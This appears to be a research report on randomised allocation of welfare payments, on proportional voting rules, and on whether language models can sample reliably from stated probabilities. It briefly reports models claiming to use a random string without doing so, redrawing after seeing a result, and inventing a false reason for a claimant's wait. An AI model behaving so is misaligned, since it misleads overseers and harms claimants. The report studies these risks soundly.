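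*Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) explains Lackner's simplest test of proportionality. If each person supports a single option and never changes it, each option should win in proportion to its number of supporters. Lackner and Maly proved that no method that weights people by how often they have lost passes this test. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) also finds that few perpetual voting rules are proportional even in such simple cases. Lackner also studied *dry spells*, the number of times in a row a person can lose.

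Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, set a stronger standard. If 30% of voters agree in every round, they should approve of at least 30% of the decisions. If they agree in only half of the rounds, they should approve of at least 15%. *Sequential Phragmén* is a rule that comes close to this standard without using information about future rounds. Each decision creates one unit of load, which the rule divides among the people who supported the chosen option. In each round, the rule picks the option that keeps the highest resulting load on any of its supporters as low as possible.

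Suppose three of ten voters always support "pay now" and seven always support "check first". For claim 1, checking would put a load of 1/7 on each of its supporters and paying would put 1/3 on each of its supporters, so the system checks. For claim 2, another check would raise the load to 2/7, which is still less than 1/3, so it checks again. For claim 3, the load would be 3/7, so the system pays. It also pays claim 6, and the two options tie at claim 9. If it breaks the tie in favour of paying, it pays claims 3, 6 and 9, as stride scheduling does. Otherwise it pays claim 10 instead of claim 9.

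The frequency is right, but these three payments avoid only 6 points of hardship, fewer than the average of 15 under random choice. The rule counts only whether a voter approves of a decision, not how much is at stake. The three voters can partly correct this by supporting "pay now" on claims 2, 5 and 8 and abstaining on the rest, which wins them claims 5 and 8 and avoids 18 points of hardship. They lose claim 2 because the other side has not yet built up enough load.

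Chandak and colleagues study two other rules that need more information about the future. The *Method of Equal Shares* requires the number of rounds in advance. It gives each voter a budget and charges the supporters of each winning option. In this example, it would check the first seven claims, by which point the larger group would have spent its budget, and then pay the last three. *Proportional Approval Voting* is applied to all the rounds together. It would make exactly three prompt payments, but any three claims could receive them. In data from US elections, this rule spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing the most popular option each time, with almost no loss of average satisfaction.

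An agency might prefer a fixed formula that scores every claim the same way and uses no record of past decisions. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask whether one such formula can still treat different viewpoints proportionally. Each person has a preferred set of weights for ranking cases. Simply averaging these weights can fail to give proportional results. If 70% of people want one ranking and 30% want exactly the reverse, the average gives the majority's ranking every time.

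The *angular mean* treats each set of weights as a direction and finds the direction with the smallest average squared angle to all of them. If the features of the cases are spread evenly in every direction, then over the long run each group provably agrees with the resulting ranking on at least its proportional share of pairs of cases. No fixed formula of this kind can guarantee the same within every batch, but the gap shrinks quickly as batches get larger.

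When two groups have exactly opposite rankings, the angular mean points 54° away from the majority's direction and agrees with the two groups on 70% and 30% of pairs. It can do this only by giving weight to some feature that neither group cares about. In the benefit office, an irrelevant detail would then decide some of the cases, which would be close to using a keyed hash. A proportional rule still needs some source of variation when people disagree completely, and an open lottery would be easier to explain.

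### When are stakes a poor guide?

Choosing by stakes requires someone to measure them. If the office's estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the true stakes, and both follow normal distributions, the office can expect only half of the possible gain over random choice. The errors can also repeatedly affect the same people, such as claimants who describe their situation badly. Jain and colleagues found that partial lotteries made outcomes only slightly worse when predictions were poor, so the office may lose little by drawing lots between claims with similar scores.

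A quota can't make the claimants honest either. Jackson and Sonnenschein's method works because the same person reports on many problems and has to choose between them. The welfare officer can have a quota of 30 urgent claims in 100, but a claimant with a single claim gives up nothing by calling it urgent, so the agency still needs evidence from her, such as an eviction notice.

The office may also have to decide before it knows what will arrive next. It could pay claim 2 at once, or save the payment in case a more urgent claim comes later. Ball and Kattwinkel show that an officer with a quota may then misreport claims to save her most useful labels. In their extreme example, she cares about the result for only one of ten kinds of claim. She uses the labels she needs least for the other nine, and at least 80% of decisions are wrong however patient she is. If she cares even slightly about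 every kind, the errors eventually disappear, but this can take arbitrarily long. Deciding a day's claims together avoids much of the problem.

Even with perfect measurements, the prompt payment that one claimant misses goes to another. She may accept that the other person needed the money more urgently, which is a better reason for making her wait than a counter being ahead of its target. She has a stronger complaint if her claim would have counted as urgent in most weeks, and so would have been paid promptly under a fixed threshold, but has to wait only because this week's other claims were more urgent.

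The office can still give people with modest needs some chance by using a weighted lottery, as Broome recommends. In the example, it could give claims 2, 5 and 8 a 70% chance each and the other seven about 13% each, then use a systematic draw to keep the total at exactly three. On average, this would avoid about 22 points of hardship and protect about 38 points of public money. Both figures are better than under an equal lottery, and the office would keep 57% of the improvement over that lottery that it would get by choosing strictly by stakes.

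## Can current language models carry out either method?

So far, this report has assumed that the system has a perfect random number generator and a perfect record of its choices. An agency might instead give the claims to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and tell it in words to follow the 30/70 mix.

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. For each token, the network calculates the probability of every possible continuation, and separate software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* adjusts the probabilities. At temperature 1 the software uses them unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more even. If the network gave "pay" a probability of 0.3 and "check" a probability of 0.7 at the start of its answer, this random choice would give each claim the independent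 draw the agency wants. If the office also starts a new conversation for every claim, the model has no memory of earlier claims, so nothing links one draw to the next. Independent draws therefore require only that the model produces the right probability.

Frequency matching requires information about earlier choices, which a model doesn't have in a new conversation. The office must either keep a counter outside the model or copy a record of past decisions into each prompt.

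### What happens when a model makes one choice at a time?

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested separate draws with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They asked for one choice per call, with 200 calls for each target mix. When the prompt asked for A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, GPT-4o answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B all 200 times. The instruction affected which option the model chose but didn't produce a mixture. In the benefit office, such a model would check every ambiguous claim and pay none of them promptly.

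A higher temperature would not solve this. When asked for a 70/30 mix, the model assigned A about 2.5 million times the probability of B. At temperature 2, the highest that OpenAI allows, A would still be about 1,600 times as likely, and a 70/30 mix would need a temperature of about 17. Asking for a mixture made the model more one-sided, since A was only about 670 times as likely as B without any instruction about proportions.

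Jang and colleagues then compared ten prompts on five target mixes. They measured the distance between the target shares and the actual ones. For two options, this is the error in either share, so a model that never chooses a 30% option has a distance of 0.30. Eight of the prompts asked for one choice per call. One of these was the plain request, and the other seven added help, such as a report of the model's past bias, 20 examples, or an instruction to reason step by step. The average distance for these eight prompts was between 0.43 and 0.52. The other two prompts asked GPT-4o to describe the mix, either by listing 20 choices or by stating the probabilities, and the average distance was 0.03.

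This gap is less surprising given that the target was in the prompt, so a model could describe a 70/30 mix by repeating it. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, and the model had to estimate the share of each answer itself. GPT-4o's average distance from the real results was 0.22 when it described all the answers in one call, and 0.46 when it answered 100 times, each time in the role of a person with a given age, income, party and so on. So the model described a mix better than it sampled from one even when it wasn't told the mix.

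The results from one of the eight prompts show why reasoning did not help. GPT-4o had to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and then pick the option whose range contained it. For the 70/30 mix, A had the range up to 0.7. Every number GPT-4o produced was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose A. In two tasks with five options, its answer matched its number in only 37.5% of calls in one task and 20% in the other.

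### Why do models collapse to one answer?

Developers first train a *base model* to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which is called *post-training*. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five target mixes. After post-training, the average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B.

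The developers of another model, OLMo-2, published a version from every stage of its training, so the researchers could measure how the distance changed. It was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on people's preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. More training does not always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on computer code, but not on instructions, had a distance of 0.17, slightly lower than its base model's.

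These are averages, and the 70/30 mix is an exception. On that target, the post-trained Llama model had a distance of only 0.02, while its base model had 0.15. The comparison also covers only fairly small models, because large ones rarely come with a matching base version.

Jang and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. If training rewards a model for giving the best single answer to a prompt, the model earns the most reward by giving that answer every time, which is also the right policy according to the standard objection to randomising. A model trained this way may therefore keep giving that answer even when it is instructed to mix its answers.

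Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same kind of change when they asked models for a random digit. After post-training, OLMo-3 gave one digit a probability of 69%, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%.

### Do newer models do better?

Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other models. The table shows the results when they asked for a 70/30 mix in two separate runs of 200 calls, with GPT-4o for comparison.

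| Model | Share of the most common answer, first run (target 70%) | Distance from the target mix, second run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 0.13 |

GPT-5.4 came closest, with errors of 7 percentage points in the first run and 13 in the second. The share in 200 true random draws has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so chance might almost explain the first error, but not the second.

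*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions, one of which was a yes-or-no draw with a 70% chance. With 1,000 separate calls for each distribution, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test on all 15.

The test was strict enough that, with 1,000 calls, a model fails on the 70/30 mix if its share is off by more than about 3.7 percentage points, an error that some agencies could tolerate. But Zhao and colleagues point out that with separate calls, the random part of the error shrinks as the number of calls grows, while the bias stays the same. Over a million claims, a model that paid 26% of them promptly instead of 30% would make 40,000 too few prompt payments, compared with a standard deviation of 458 for correct draws.

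The bias can also be easy to exploit. Gu and colleagues told three recent Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. If a patrol does this, an attacker succeeds 75% of the time wherever he attacks. Over 1,024 independent choices, each made in a separate call, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server about 70% of the time, another about 30%, and the remaining two almost never. An attacker who noticed this would succeed 99.9% of the time. The success rate would also be 99.9% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash.

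The order of the options can also affect the model's choices. When the researchers asked it to choose equally among left, right, up, down and fire, it favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right". An office that rewrote its prompt might therefore change its mix of decisions without intending to.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and none of the studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026. These may do better, but an agency should test the model it plans to use with several hundred identical calls before relying on its choices.

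### Can a model match frequencies within one conversation?

A model can correct for its earlier choices if it can see them. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for one random digit at a time, with all its previous digits in the prompt. The overall shares came reasonably close to equal, but the model tended to avoid digits it had given in the last ten or so choices. This resembles a correcting coin, except that nobody had set the strength of the correction. When the prompt included only the last digit, the shares were badly biased and the model tended to alternate between low digits and 7.

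Asking for many choices in a single reply also brings the totals closer to the target. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the best model passed on 40% of the 15 distributions when it produced 1,000 draws in one reply, although the median model still passed on only one. Longer replies made the results worse. Gu and colleagues found that models often failed to produce the requested number of draws, and that some replies repeated a pattern every ten digits.

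Short lists work much better. In a test by Jang and colleagues, the distance between GPT-4o's choices and the 70/30 mix was 0.30 when the list contained one choice and 0.05 when it contained ten. But the order was not random. When they compared ten lists of 20 choices for each target, the order was almost the same every time. In lists of fair coin tosses, GPT-4o switched between heads and tails roughly three times in four, while a real coin switches half the time.

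Suppose the office asks the model for a list of 20 decisions each morning and uses them in order. The list may contain six "pay now" and 14 "check first" decisions, as intended, but the "pay now" decisions would be in nearly the same places every day. This method has the same weaknesses as a running counter that restarts each morning. Ordinary software could shuffle the list, but it could just as easily produce the whole list.

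Keeping a record in the prompt is also slow, because the model must finish each decision before starting the next. The office doesn't need the full record, since a running counter stores only two numbers. If software keeps those numbers and works out which option is due, the model has nothing left to choose.

### Can a model make its own random numbers?

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) proposed a prompt that makes a model better at independent random draws. It tells the model to write a complicated random string and then calculate its choice from that string, using a calculation the model devises itself. For instance, the model might write "k7Qz", add the standard computer codes of the four characters (107 + 55 + 81 + 122 = 365), and divide the sum by 10, which leaves a remainder of 5. If remainders of 0, 1 and 2 mean "pay now" and the others mean "check first", the model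 checks this claim.

The characters don't have to be perfectly random, because adding them up evens out their biases. Misaki and Akiba prove a limit for the case where the characters are independent and the model divides by a prime number *M*. Apart from the ordinary variation between samples, the distance between the remainders and an even spread is then at most

½ × √(*M* − 1) × (2*d*₁) × (2*d*₂) × … × (2*dₙ*),

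where *dᵢ* is the distance of character *i*'s own remainder from an even spread. If *M* is 11 and every character has a distance of 0.25, each factor is a half, and ten characters reduce the limit to 0.0015. They prove a similar result for characters that depend on each other, but the model then has to use a more complicated calculation.

The method was tested on five models. One test was a coin that should land heads 30% of the time and tails 70%. The table shows the average error over ten runs of 100 calls.

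| Model | Average error with a plain prompt, in percentage points | With a random string |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| o4-mini | 28.0 | 13.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary random number generator | 4.0 | – |

With the random string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were nearly as accurate as a true random generator. Both write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. GPT-4o and o4-mini improved a lot but were still clearly biased. All the models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

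The method also worked against opponents that look for patterns. Misaki and Akiba had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs, in matches of 100 games. The programs could see all of both players' previous moves, while the model could not. With the random string, the model's average score was close to zero, like a truly random player's. It scored lower when the prompt told it to vary its moves but didn't mention a string, and it lost consistently when it could choose freely.

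However, the method depends on the model's arithmetic. On a task with nine options, DeepSeek-R1's distance from the target fell from 0.45 with a string of 8 characters to 0.14 with about 24, but rose to 0.26 with about 140, probably because longer sums led to more mistakes. Some small models were worse at simulating a fair coin with the string than without it.

A model can also use the string badly. QwQ-32B began 947 of 1,000 strings with the character 7. In 50 of the 1,000 calls, it chose heads or tails from the first character alone, and 45 of those strings began with 7, so nearly all of those calls gave tails. Misaki and Akiba warn that a model may claim to have used the string without doing so if the prompt doesn't require it to write out its calculation.

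If a benefit office uses a written calculation, an auditor can repeat it but can't tell whether the string was random. The model reads the claim before it writes the string, so details of the claim could influence the string and therefore the decision. The claim can't influence a random number generated outside the model.

### Can training fix the probabilities?

If post-training causes much of the failure, different training might correct it. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues tried this on 12 models in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026). The models came from four families and had between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The researchers trained each model to produce random numbers from 24 types of distribution, then tested it on 12 other types, including a yes-or-no draw.

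They compared two training methods. *Soft-target* training gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. In the benefit office, this would mean training it to assign 30% probability to the first token of "pay now" and 70% to the first token of "check first". *Hard-target* training gives the model examples with one answer each, drawn at random from the target mix. The same prompt would appear many times, with "pay now" as the answer in about 30% of cases. Because each example contains less information, hard-target training used about ten times as many updates.

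Both methods worked about equally well. Baldelli and colleagues measured error by sorting the model's numbers by size and comparing them with those of an ideal sample. On distributions that the models had not seen in training, this error fell by a median factor of two to four. The improvement also held when the prompt was reworded. Across four rewordings tried on one model, the worst result after training was better than the best result before it.

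The results were less consistent when the random choice was part of a larger task, as it would be in the benefit office. The researchers asked the models to write medical exam questions with the correct answer in positions A, B, C and D equally often. After soft-target training, the distance from equal shares fell from 0.17 to 0.06 for GPT-OSS-20B but rose from 0.07 to 0.19 for Llama-3.2-3B. These figures count only usable questions, and soft-target training reduced the proportion of those for seven of the 12 models.

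Both methods also made the models substantially worse at arithmetic word problems. Baldelli and colleagues think this may be because the training examples contained short answers without reasoning. The harm would outweigh the benefit for an agency whose system has to compare payslips with declared income.

They also found that the random-string prompt was less accurate and less reliable on their models than their training, and took more computation per draw. But they recommend their own method mainly when nobody can write down the distribution or list the valid answers, as with a request for a random city. When the distribution is known, they say, an ordinary random number generator is exact and takes less computation. The benefit office knows its mix and has only two options, so it has little reason to retrain a model.

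### Why not use an outside generator or counter?

This is the simplest remedy, but it can fail if the random number generator is set up badly. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run short programs to produce random digits. The programs were correct, but the system that ran them apparently started the generator from the same value every time, so separate calls gave the same result. If this happened in the benefit office, every claim would get the same random number, and the office would pay all of them or none.

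The fault disappeared when the prompt told the model to seed the generator with the current time and the model did so. Gemini 3 Pro followed this instruction well, but Gemini 2.5 did not always. Even with time-based seeds, calls made at almost the same moment could produce biased results, which is a serious problem for an office that runs many copies at once.

The models did much better when the researchers put a random number in the prompt. Versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters or more correctly used the number to choose among ten digits with equal probability, and a 32-billion-parameter version also chose correctly when the probabilities were unequal. A model may therefore be able to use a random number correctly even though it can't generate one. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampling tool that keeps its own state between calls.

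Such a tool could also match frequencies by returning the next card from a shuffled block, or the next step of a systematic draw, instead of the result of an independent draw. The agency could then switch methods without changing the model or its prompt.

It is safer for the software to call the model and make the random draws itself than to let the model call a random-number tool. When Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 such tools, it often used the wrong function names or inputs, though newer models may be more reliable. A model that controls the tool could also make a second draw after seeing the first. The office could have the model read each claim and label it "clearly pay", "clearly check" or "ambiguous". The software would record the label and make a draw only for ambiguous claims, which keeps the assessment separate from the draws, as Blanc and Charikar's algorithm does.

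### What is left for the model to get wrong?

The model still has to recognise which claims are ambiguous, and neither a generator nor a counter can help with that. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are truly ambiguous. The model overlooks ten of them and wrongly labels 45 of the 900 clear claims as ambiguous. The software then makes draws for 135 claims, a third of which the model should have decided on their merits. With frequency matching, the records will still show an almost perfect 30/70 split.

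In the kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, language models chose a coin flip much less often than people did, which gives some reason to expect such mistakes. The model may also label identical claims differently. If it labels one flatmate's claim ambiguous and the other's clear, the two flatmates can get different answers even if the office uses a keyed hash. The agency can measure both problems by having experienced staff label a sample of claims and by running the same claims through the model several times.

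The model must also follow the result of the draw. GPT-4o sometimes ignored a number it had produced itself, mainly in tasks with five options. The successful tests with supplied numbers used abstract choices such as digits and colours, where the model had no reason to favour one answer. They don't show whether a model would follow a draw that required it to check first if it had just read a moving letter about an eviction. The office can avoid this risk by having the software carry out the decision, so that the model can't change it.

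The model might still write the letter to the claimant. If it receives only the decision, with no mention of the draw, it may invent a reason for the wait, such as a problem with her payslips, and she may waste time trying to fix it. The software should therefore give the model the real reason or insert a fixed explanation into the letter.
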